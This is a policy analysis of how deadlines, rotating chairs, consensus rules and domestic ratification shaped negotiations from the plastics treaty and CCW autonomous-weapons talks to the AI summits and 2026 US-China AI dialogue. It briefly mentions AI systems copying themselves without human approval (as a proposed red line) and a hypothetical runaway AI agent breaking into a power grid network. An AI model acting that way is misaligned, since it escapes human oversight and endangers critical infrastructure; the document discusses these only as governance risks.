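In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly called for a treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. Negotiators failed to finish at what was meant to be their last session, in Busan, South Korea, and met again in Geneva in August 2025. Around a hundred countries wanted limits on plastic production, while oil and petrochemical producers wanted a treaty about waste. The chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, offered two compromise drafts in the final days, and governments accepted neither. The session closed without a date for the next one.

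Vayas Valdivieso then resigned, and governments met for one day in February 2026 to elect a successor, Julio Cordano of Chile. By then they were more than a year past their original deadline. The producing countries had the better fallback, since they could keep making plastic while the talks continued.

Supporters of production limits might have called a vote, but governments had never settled whether they could. The draft rules of procedure allow votes when efforts at consensus fail. Several oil producers disputed that rule in Paris in 2023, and delegates spent much of the first two days of a five-day session on it. They then recorded their disagreement and moved on, an outcome that helped the countries that expected to be outvoted later.

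### Postponing the hardest issue: the Pandemic Agreement

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) started work on a pandemic treaty in December 2021, aiming to adopt it at their annual assembly in May 2024. They missed that date, and the assembly gave them up to one more year. In May 2025 it adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, after a committee vote of 124 to none with 11 abstentions. The text left out the detailed terms of its most disputed part.

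That part is a bargain between countries where new diseases may emerge and countries with large drug companies. The first group would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would make a fifth of their production of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Governments agreed on these broad figures but left the operating rules, such as who must sign a contract and when, to an annex due at the May 2026 assembly.

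Splitting off an issue can weaken whoever cares about it most, because the others already have what they wanted. The Dayton agreement, for example, took effect with Brčko still unsettled. By contrast, no government can sign the Pandemic Agreement until the assembly has adopted the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Developing countries therefore kept their bargaining power. Countries with big drug industries gained time, and the WHO gained an adopted text in the year that the United States withdrew from the talks. But any delay to the annex also delays everything else in the agreement, including the less controversial duties on prevention and surveillance.

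An agreement on frontier AI could use the same approach. Governments might accept a duty to report serious incidents long before they agree on a compute threshold, meaning a limit or trigger based on the number of operations used to train a model. If they leave the threshold to an annex, governments that want it should insist that the rest of the agreement cannot take effect until the threshold is agreed. Those that mostly want incident reports should resist that condition.

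### A mandate runs out: autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. For more than a decade, its 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group had to work by consensus and report to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, though the parties preferred it to finish before the end of 2025, according to the CCW's *Final report* (2025).

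The CCW expert group on autonomous weapons met for ten days a year and used all three years it had. By September 2025, 42 countries were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft, and a year later more than 70 were, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In March 2026 the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, warned that waiting could mean being "overtaken by technological developments" (bdnews24, 2026). On 4 September, the last day of the group's final session, American and Russian opposition still put the outcome in doubt (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*).

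The group did adopt a report that day. It characterised the weapons, affirmed that the laws of war apply to them, and called for human judgement and control in their use. The following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions but wanted the group to continue as a forum for discussion.

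Russia blocked the review conference's agenda on the opening Monday. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support earlier in the week. The fullest account of how the proposal failed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, the key parts of the text were all in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday the proposed "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. After midnight it became a protocol again, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption that it would be a protocol, and then the same instrument without the presumption.

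At about two in the morning, the text still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the prohibitions had gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

The result is a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide whether it is binding only after they have drafted it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The new wording goes further than the old in one respect, since the experts must now work on an instrument and not only on elements of one. The International Committee of the Red Cross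 (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

Russia and the United States gained most. Both kept a forum in which they can take part without accepting new rules, and each can block a binding outcome in 2028 as well. The majority gave up its main demand to keep the forum and get an agreed list of elements to build on.

### How consensus turns a deadline into a veto

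The CCW's consensus rule gives every country a veto, but the veto has little effect early in a negotiation, because supporters of a strong text can refuse a weak one and keep talking. At the deadline, they have to choose between accepting the weak text and losing the forum. A country content with no new rules faces a much easier choice, so it can wait for the others to make concessions.

A simple calculation shows how much the decision rule affects the strictness of a text that can pass. Suppose each of the 128 parties will accept rules up to some level of strictness between 0 (no new rules) and 1 (a complete ban), and that these limits are drawn uniformly at random. The k-th lowest of n such limits is on average k/(n + 1). Under consensus, the strictest text that can pass is at the lowest limit, which averages 1/129 (less than 0.01). If a two-thirds majority could adopt a text, 86 parties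 would have to accept it, so the strictest possible text would be at the 43rd lowest limit, which averages 43/129, or a third. With a simple majority of 65, the average would be about a half.

The calculation explains why growing support achieved so little in Geneva, although real governments' limits are not random and strictness has more than one dimension. Each new supporter makes a stricter agreement possible by vote but leaves the lowest limit unchanged. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Worldwide, it counts 130 supporters and about a dozen opponents, according to Edwards (2026), *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

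Consensus also applies to procedure, which gives opponents a way to use up the time before a deadline:

- In November 2024 the convention's annual meeting had to take place informally. Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024).
- In 2025 three regional groups told the secretariat that they could not find anyone to chair the annual meeting. The eventual chair took the job on the understanding that the meeting would shrink from three days to one, with no general debate. It lasted 31 minutes, as Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* recorded.
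- In 2026 the dispute over the agenda disrupted a conference that had only five days.

Renewing a CCW mandate also takes consensus. The World Health Assembly could extend the pandemic talks even if some members objected, but a single CCW party could have ended the expert group by refusing every new mandate. The 2028 date has the same weakness, because supporters of a treaty will again lose their forum if they hold out for too much.

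Chairs can sometimes override an objection, as Espinosa did in Cancún against Bolivia, which had no allies in the room. Few chairs would try it against the United States or Russia, and it would achieve little, since a treaty cannot bind a state that refuses to join it. The best argument for consensus is that even a weak text might restrain the main military powers if they have accepted it. The United Kingdom and Russia both prefer to keep the subject within the CCW, and Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing it elsewhere would be counterproductive.

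Russia's preference gives the majority some leverage, if the majority is willing to leave. Governments that could not get a ban on anti-personnel mines through the CCW negotiated one outside it in 1997, and did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Løvold concludes that states serious about autonomous weapons will now have to negotiate outside the CCW too. A treaty without the largest powers can still reduce the use of weapons that many armies buy and make using them less respectable, but it would be much less useful for frontier AI, because nearly all the relevant computing power is in two countries.

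### Dates that nobody has to meet: the Red Lines call

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, rather than a negotiating body, set 2026 as the deadline for negotiations on autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) pointed out that he leaves office at the end of the year, so he will no longer be in office once the deadline passes.

The other date comes from the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter that campaigners launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it at the start, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and leading AI researchers. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, with strong enforcement. The organisers suggested possible red lines, including giving AI control over nuclear weapons and letting AI systems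 copy themselves without human approval.

Less than four weeks remain, and no AI instrument that governments have signed or endorsed does this. No global forum, including the UN's Global Dialogue, had a mandate to try. The date in the call was only a target for governments.

The letter may still have been useful, because a public date lets campaigners ask each government what it has done. But the climate talks suggest that governments also have to adopt the date themselves. Scientists and activists had called for a new climate treaty for years, yet the 2015 date began to shape what governments did only after Durban, when they had written it into their own mandate, opened a single negotiation to meet it and agreed on work to finish in the years before. For red lines on AI, a government or group of governments would have to sponsor such a mandate and decide at the outset whether one country's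 objection is enough to stop the talks.

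## Rotating presidencies and summit hosts

A government that sponsors talks on frontier AI will probably want to chair them too, because the chair controls much of what happens before the deadline. Chairs decide when delegates meet, what they discuss first and how long they spend on it. They usually write the draft, so everyone else has to argue for changes to the chair's wording. They meet delegations one at a time and learn what each would accept. They also decide when to declare a text agreed, as Espinosa did in Cancún.

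Few chairs of international negotiations hold the role for long. The presidency of the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate laws, passes to a different member state every six months. The AI summits have a different host each time.

### What a chair can do with the job

Jonas Tallberg, in *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union* (2006), argues that governments give chairs these powers because talks without a chair go wrong in predictable ways. The agenda becomes overcrowded or keeps shifting. The parties hide their limits so well that they miss a deal all of them would have accepted. Nobody can speak for the group to outsiders. A chair who has heard every party's limits in confidence can write a compromise that fits within them, which partly overcomes the secrecy that delays agreement in the bargaining model.

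The same knowledge helps the chair's own government. Suppose three governments are negotiating how many times a year data centres will be inspected. All of them want at least one inspection, and their upper limits are four, five and eight. The chair knows that any number from one to four would pass. It can propose four if its own government likes inspections, or one if it doesn't, and present that number as the only possible compromise. The others can't easily tell whether that is true.

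Tallberg tested the theory on six EU negotiations between 1999 and 2002. In each, the presidency held a position at one end of the range of opinion, which makes its influence easier to see but harder to exert. Tallberg asked whether each result would have been the same with a different government in the chair.

In the first half of 1999, Germany used its presidency to force an unplanned reopening of an informal agreement. Under the previous presidency, governments had informally agreed on a directive about scrapping old cars. Germany, which has a large car industry, delayed the formal adoption until the end of its term and meanwhile gathered enough allies to block it. In the same months it steered talks on farm spending towards a result close to its own position paper, partly by keeping some options out of the discussion. Finland used its term later that year more constructively, to establish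 an EU policy towards northern Europe that few others had thought urgent.

### How much of this is real power

Many scholars of the EU doubted that the Council presidency mattered much. They often quoted Jean-Louis Dewost, a former head of the Council's legal service, who called it a responsibility without power. Only the European Commission can propose laws, so a presidency mostly works on files it has inherited. Other members expect it to be neutral, and they can make counter-proposals or wait a few months for a chair they prefer.

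Häge's (2019) review, *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, finds strong evidence that the presidency has the power to decide which files get meetings, and other members accept this power as legitimate. In most policy areas, between 10% and 35% of the variation over time in the share of working-level meetings coincides with changes of presidency. A hostile chair can normally do no worse than delay a file by six months.

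The second is the power to shape the content of the deal, and findings on it conflict. Most case studies find that chairs have little influence. Mareike Kleine, a political scientist, argues that a chair with a strong interest in the outcome loses the trust it needs as a broker, and so tends to shelve the proposal. The United Kingdom did this in 1992 with a directive on working time that it disliked. Nearly all the statistical studies find that chairs do get more of what they want, but Kleine's argument suggests a reason to distrust that result. If chairs shelve the proposals on which they are outvoted, the ones they finish will be those where they were already close to the majority.

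*The Council Presidency* (Warntjen, 2008) is one of the more careful attempts to measure the effect. Warntjen took 94 disputed issues in EU laws and estimated how each would have ended if nobody had special powers. One estimate assumed hard bargaining, in which the least enthusiastic government whose vote is still needed gets its way. The other assumed compromise and averaged all the governments' positions, giving more weight to those with more votes and those that cared more. Warntjen then counted how often the real outcome was closer to a government's wishes than the estimate was.

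On the hard-bargaining estimate, a typical government without the Commission's support did better than predicted 14.5% of the time, or 30.8% if it held the presidency when the law was signed. On the compromise estimate, the figures were 28.2% and 43.7%. Holding the presidency earlier in the process brought no reliable gain, which suggests that the advantage comes from chairing the end of negotiations, when time is short and the chair knows more than anyone else. Warntjen concedes that presidencies may instead be hurrying through laws that already suit them.

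Studies of the EU budget provide stronger evidence. Governments receive a larger share of the money when they chair the budget talks, and a chair cannot simply set aside a budget it dislikes, because the EU needs one every year. So chairs probably do have some influence over content, though much less than over the timetable.

### Six months to close a file

The end of a presidency is a real deadline for the chair but often only a target for other governments. The chair loses control of the file and the credit for finishing it, and with 27 EU members taking turns, its next presidency is thirteen and a half years away. Another government loses only through the delay itself. If waiting six months would reduce a deal's value to that government by 5%, it should wait whenever it expects terms more than about 5% better under the next chair. The chair is then more eager for a deal than the other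 governments, as Clinton was at Camp David.

Presidencies respond by choosing priority files and pushing them hard. Belgium held the chair in the first half of 2024, with European elections due in June. *Brokering Deals in EU Trilogues* (Laloux, Delreux and Mercenier, 2026) followed all 158 files that were pending when Belgium's term began. (Trilogues are the closed meetings where the Council, the European Parliament and the Commission settle the text of a law.) Belgium had named 84 of the files as priorities, and it reached a deal on 47 of those (56%) but only 11 of the other 74 (15%). The priority files looked harder than the rest on two measures, the number of Council meetings they needed and the attention they drew from lobbyists. After allowing for such differences, the odds of a deal were still 6.7 times higher for a priority file.

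This is one presidency, and the approaching elections also gave the Parliament a reason to hurry. Still, it explains why lobbyists read a presidency's programme so closely. In January 2024 an environmental campaigner told Euronews (2024) it was "concerning" that Belgium spoke only of advancing an air quality law, not of concluding it. The Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU likewise listed AI among the negotiations it meant to advance in early 2026. A deal to amend the AI Act followed that May.

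A chair in a hurry can also put off the hardest issues. In June 2017, negotiators on new rules for organic farming held their final trilogue two days before Malta handed the presidency to Estonia. They postponed the most contentious issues, including pesticide residues. According to *Last chance for organic sector reform*, published by the British farmers' union NFU, failure would have left Estonia to decide whether to make the rules a priority.

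The EU has softened the effects of rotation. Three successive presidencies now write an 18-month programme together, and a permanent staff of officials serves all of them. Since 2009 the EU has had permanent chairs for its leaders' summits and its foreign ministers' meetings. Häge points out that these bodies deal with long-running questions, where changing the chair every six months does the most harm. Frontier AI seems to be another such question.

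### A new host and a new subject each time

The AI summits have none of these safeguards. The host picks the date, guests and subject, writes the declaration, and does not have to follow the previous host's agenda. This gives it more control than an EU presidency has, but less power over its guests, since any of them can decline to sign.

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government wanted to talk about severe risks from the most capable models. Everyone it invited, including China, signed the declaration. On the second day it met a smaller group that was mostly allies and did not include China, and this group agreed a separate statement on testing models for safety. The main promise from Bletchley was a scientific report on AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

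South Korea co-hosted the May 2024 Seoul summit with the United Kingdom and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Governments kept their Bletchley promise by having an interim version of the scientific report ready in time. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not join their statement. The ministers hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, and 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by then.

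For the Paris summit in February 2025, France, with India as co-chair, widened the subject to include jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. It invited about 90 countries and covered safety in a track on trust, one of several, according to GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. A draft of the statement leaked, and RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a Times report that the United States wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text still had "sustainable" in its title, and the United States did not sign it. Neither did the United Kingdom, which had started the summit series, complaining that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The statement did not include the ministers' thresholds.

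As host of the February 2026 summit in New Delhi, India chose to focus on development and the practical uses of AI. The United States came back and endorsed the declaration, but its delegation rejected global governance of AI outright. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the American think tank IAPS, describes the declaration as largely aspirational language from earlier UN resolutions. AI companies made new commitments to share information on how people use their models and to test them in more languages. At Seoul, they had promised not to release models whose risks they could not control. China sent a smaller delegation than it had to Paris, and IAPS suggests this was partly because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday.

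Switzerland will host the AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the announcement by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the government's two priorities as the opportunities AI offers and its safe and responsible use. The announcement does not mention frontier AI, but the Swiss have left the agenda open enough to add it. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is leading the preparations.

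**United Arab Emirates, 2028.** The UAE will host the 2028 summit and co-chair the Geneva summit, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026). It has not yet announced an agenda for 2028.

The gaps between summits have grown from under seven months to sixteen. The scientific report is the one early promise that governments have kept throughout, with full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Unlike the summits, it has a permanent secretariat, which the British government funds regardless of which country hosts the summit. One case doesn't prove that a secretariat helps governments keep a promise, and the report may also have continued because scientists find it easier to agree on a report than governments do on thresholds.

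### The companies' deadline

The Seoul promise was unusually specific. Each company would publish a framework setting out the thresholds at which it would consider a model's risks intolerable and how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's summary, records that the details of the thresholds were due before the summit in France. More organisations signed up later, and the UK government added them to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before that summit began.

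The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, checked the 16 original signatories nine days after the summit opened and found that most, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had missed the deadline for at least one part of the promise. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives the totals from the group's tracker: six companies had fully complied, four had partly complied and six had fallen short.

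The date still had an effect. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI all published documents in the first ten days of February, though xAI's was only a draft. This looks like the bunching that Roth and others found in the laboratory. A company that published nothing lost little beyond bad publicity, so for most of them the date was more a target than a binding deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the American AI evaluator METR, names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. A year after the deadline, IAPS reported that several were still missing.

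In Paris, governments noted the voluntary commitments in their statement but left it to campaigners and researchers to count who had kept them. California lawmakers went further, and since January 2026 the state has required the largest developers to publish the kind of framework promised in the commitments.

### Proposals for a more permanent series

The month before the Paris summit, a group of 30 researchers and former officials proposed dividing each summit in two to protect the series' original subject. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) warned that later hosts might lack the first hosts' expertise in AI safety. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Its member countries would set the agenda, and leading companies would take part, possibly only as observers. Countries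 would qualify on criteria such as their AI capabilities, subject to periodic review. The group suggested 16 possible members, including the United States, China and the EU. Track 2 would be open to many more countries, and the host would decide how to use it.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, July 2026) reviewed progress and found that the series still had informal governance, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas set by the host.

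| | Proposal of January 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Track 1 countries bid and vote, with rotation between regions and two years' notice | Hosts known up to 2028, but no Track 1 group to choose them |
| Secretariat | A small core team that stays on from one summit to the next | Each host makes its own arrangements |
| Participation | Two tracks, with companies admitted to Track 1 | Not adopted |
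| Agenda | A Track 1 committee keeps a roadmap for several years, and three successive hosts coordinate | The host decides, though the 2028 host co-chairs in 2027 |
| Frequency | Every year, with a smaller technical and ministerial meeting in between | Sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva |

Governments have made the most progress on hosting, which requires the least of them. The January memo recommended that they name three hosts within six months, and they took about thirteen months to settle on India, Switzerland and the UAE. Knowing future hosts in advance helps with planning but does not keep a subject on the agenda.

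The memo has weaknesses. Two of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would probably gain a place in Track 1. Its plan would also leave hosts the final say over what their summits produce, so a host could still publish an empty declaration. The larger difficulty is political, as Velasco and colleagues acknowledged. Governments joined the early summits partly because nobody asked them to accept an institution, and a committee with power over the agenda might drive some of them away. The United States seems most likely to object, given its position in New Delhi. A small secretariat that recorded each promise and reported on it at the next summit would require much less of governments than Track 1, and it would have been enough to bring the missing frameworks to ministers' attention in Paris.

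### The military summits

A separate series on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) shows that a series can keep its subject and still lose the support of its most important participants. The Netherlands hosted the first meeting in The Hague in February 2023, where about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in September 2024. The text there was more specific and included keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States endorsed it, but China did not. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

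Both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration later the same month. The obvious difference is that the Spanish text, though also voluntary, set out principles for the signatories' own armed forces, on matters such as human responsibility, testing and chains of command. The comparison is imperfect because relations between Washington and its European allies were poor that winter, and an Indian host may have been more welcome. But it is hard to find an AI summit text since 2024 that set specific expectations for governments and that both signed.

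### Whether a new host can rescue a stalled subject

A good argument for rotation is that when a subject gets stuck because the other governments don't trust the chair, the quickest remedy is a different chair. The working time directive that the United Kingdom stalled became law in 1993, and the car directive that Germany reopened became law in 2000, both under later presidencies. Mexico got most of the Copenhagen Accord adopted after the Danish hosts had failed to do so. Häge notes that other governments may even prefer shelving a file for six months to negotiating it under a biased chair.

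India did something similar when it brought the United States back, though it did not revive the dropped subject. The EU directives were still formally pending when the next presidency arrived, with a draft text and officials who knew its history. The climate convention still existed after Copenhagen, and its members had to meet again the following year. By contrast, when an AI summit host drops a subject, its successor has no pending file to pick up. No official body was responsible for the Seoul ministers' work on thresholds after May 2024, so Switzerland would have to start it again.

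The Swiss may try something like that. At New Delhi they offered Geneva as a permanent "anchor" for AI governance, tied to the UN bodies already in the city, according to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary*. The UAE will co-chair their summit and then host the next one. That alone will not keep a subject on the agenda, since India co-chaired the Paris summit and still chose its own theme for New Delhi. But Switzerland and the UAE could agree, without anyone else's signature, to put one item on both agendas, such as a public report on which companies have published safety frameworks and whether they follow them.

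## Elections, mandates and leaders' meetings

Switzerland and the UAE can put the same item on two summit agendas without seeking approval, because an agenda is not binding. A government that wants to limit what its own companies build, or let foreigners inspect them, usually also needs domestic approval. Its parliament has its own schedule, and an election can replace the people whose approval the negotiators were counting on.

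### Bargaining abroad and at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) as a two-level game. Negotiators bargain with foreign governments at one level and need approval from their own legislature, ministries and interest groups at the other. He called the set of deals that would win this domestic approval a country's win-set. Two governments can conclude an agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

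Suppose two countries are negotiating how many foreign inspections of data centres to allow each year. Country A's legislature will approve any deal with at least three, and country B's leaders will accept no more than six. The negotiators sign a deal for four. Country A then holds an election, and the new legislature insists on at least five, so the deal fails. Putnam called this involuntary defection, as opposed to a government choosing to break its word. If the election had come first, the two sides could still have agreed on five or six.

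A demanding legislature can also help its negotiator. If A's negotiator can show that the legislature will reject anything below five, B has to offer five or go without a deal. The risk is that B refuses because it thinks the legislature would accept less, or that the legislature really is that demanding and B can't offer five.

Outsiders can rarely know a win-set before a vote, and negotiators have reason to misdescribe their own. The theory therefore explains failures more easily than it predicts them. Trade agreements are a good test of it because their votes and dates are on record.

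### Negotiating authority that expires

The US Constitution gives Congress power over foreign trade, but the president does the negotiating. In 1967, at the end of a round of world trade talks, American negotiators promised to change how customs officers valued some imported chemicals. Congress refused to pass the change, which gave other governments good reason to doubt the next American offer.

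Congress limited its own power to reopen trade deals in the Trade Act of 1974, through a procedure first known as fast track and later as Trade Promotion Authority. The president must consult Congress and notify it before signing an agreement. In return, Congress votes on the whole package within a fixed time and cannot amend it. The authority expires after a few years, which creates a real deadline for negotiators. Once it lapses, Congress can amend a deal, and few governments will make their best offer if Congress can later demand more concessions.

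The Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), faced this deadline. Governments began the talks in 1986 and planned to finish at a meeting in Brussels in December 1990, but the meeting collapsed over farm subsidies. Congress let the authority continue in 1991. In mid-1993 it renewed the authority for this negotiation alone, requiring President Clinton to notify Congress of a deal by 15 December and sign by the following 15 April. A third extension looked unlikely.

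The central bargain, a November 1992 settlement between the United States and the EU on farm subsidies, nearly collapsed after French voters elected a new government the following March that rejected the terms. With about a week left, American and European negotiators agreed to let the EU reduce its subsidised exports more slowly at first. They left out film and television because they could not agree on them, and postponed parts of the services negotiations. Governments completed the talks on telecommunications and finance in 1997 but gave up on shipping.

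The Uruguay Round of trade talks closed on 15 December 1993. Congress approved the result a year later, in the last weeks of its term, after Republicans had won control of both houses of the next Congress. The House voted 288 to 146 and the Senate 76 to 24. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, had backed the deal after Clinton agreed to support a panel of judges to review WTO rulings against the United States, but Congress never created the panel.

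Members of the US House forced votes on leaving the WTO in 2000 and 2005, and lost 363 to 56 and 338 to 86. The United States has stayed in the agreement, but since December 2019 its refusal to approve new judges has left the WTO without a working appeals body.

### One trade agreement, reopened three times

The US-Korea free trade agreement was negotiated under the same kind of deadline. The US president's authority was due to expire at the end of June 2007, and the law required 90 days' notice before signing, so negotiators had to finish by the start of April. They extended their own deadline by two days and reached a deal on 1 April 2007, which was then reopened three times.

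| Reopened | What changed | Why the earlier text did not hold |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2007 | Korea accepted enforceable labour and environmental standards | Democrats had taken control of Congress in January and would not approve the deal without them |
| December 2010 | The United States kept its 2.5% car tariff until the fifth year. Korea agreed to admit 25,000 cars a year from each American maker under US safety standards, up from 6,500. Korea could protect its pork farmers for two more years. | American car workers, most carmakers and their allies in Congress opposed the 2007 terms |
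| 2018 | The United States kept its 25% tariff on trucks until 2041, instead of ending it by 2021. Korea doubled the limit on cars to 50,000. | President Trump wanted new terms and could end the agreement on 180 days' notice |

The two governments signed the agreement on 30 June 2007, hours before the authority ran out. That preserved the right to a vote without amendments but set no date for one, and Congress did not vote until October 2011. Submitting an agreement to Congress did not guarantee a prompt vote either. In April 2008 President Bush sent Congress a similar agreement with Colombia, and the House voted to switch off the timetable. It could do this because fast track is a rule of each chamber, and each chamber can change its own rules.

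Korea's government also faced pressure at home. In April 2008 its president, Lee Myung-bak, agreed to resume imports of American beef, which many Koreans associated with mad cow disease. Weeks of mass protests followed, and in June the two governments limited the trade to beef from younger cattle.

In 2010 President Obama set the Seoul G20 summit in November as the target date for settling the dispute over cars in the US–South Korea trade agreement. The negotiators missed it and settled three weeks later. The new terms won over Ford and the car workers' union, and the agreement passed the House by 278 to 151 and the Senate by 83 to 15. Reopening the agreement probably saved it, because the new terms added supporters in the United States, where it was stuck.

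In the 2018 reopening, by contrast, Trump threatened to withdraw while offering Korea relief from new steel tariffs in exchange for a quota. Congress did not vote on the result, because a law it passed in 2011 allowed the president to change some tariffs by proclamation. Korea accepted the terms because losing the agreement would have hurt it more than the United States.

The Uruguay Round and the Korean trade agreement both came together at the last minute, so haste alone can't explain why the Korean agreement was so much easier to reopen. Congress approved the Uruguay Round after one year, but it approved the Korean agreement only after four and a half, which left time for political control to change twice. The number of parties also matters. A government that wanted to reopen the WTO agreements would have to persuade more than a hundred others, whereas the United States only had to put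 pressure on Korea.

### The US-China AI talks of 2026

The AI talks between the United States and China grew out of a trade truce and still depend on it. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the one-year truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. They met again in Beijing in May 2026 and set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment to manage disputes. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum from Stanford's DigiChina, one contributor thought such bodies could stop either side from arbitrarily wrecking the truce. NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) compared the two governments' announcements and noted that neither would confirm that the truce would continue beyond 10 November.

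Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York on 20 September for trade talks, and they also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (Qin, 2026), a Chinese report of its press briefing. Officials from the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, after a promise by Presidents Biden and Xi, but they never held a second round of those talks.

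American officials announced plans for an AI incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Each government then published its own account. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, a communication channel for incidents, and a further exchange "by November 2026", according to the text quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry announced the same measures but called the forum an AI dialogue. The leaders also extended the truce by two months.

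Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. They agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI and to continue the trade truce, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without trying to define it. In public they disagreed about how to govern AI. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to stay under human control, as Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reported.

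The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had made a more specific agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement ("US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...", November 2026). Over a week later, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

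The table separates what the two governments put in writing from what officials added aloud.

| Subject | In a published text | In officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' September statements | Bessent, 10 November: it should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems |
| Incident channel | Both governments' September statements | Bessent, 10 November: either side could alert the other directly |
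| Testing models before release | Not in China's public summary | Bessent, 10 November: the two sides expected to exchange best practices |
| Humans in military decisions | In no statement after Shenzhen | Bessent, 20 November: the leaders had agreed on it |

Bessent made the 10 November remarks in a speech in New York, which The Straits Times covered in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

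The public statements do not specify who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what a government should do after receiving an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article also cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If a runaway AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, for example, an American official would have to decide quickly whether to report it, and a Chinese official would have to decide whether to believe the report.

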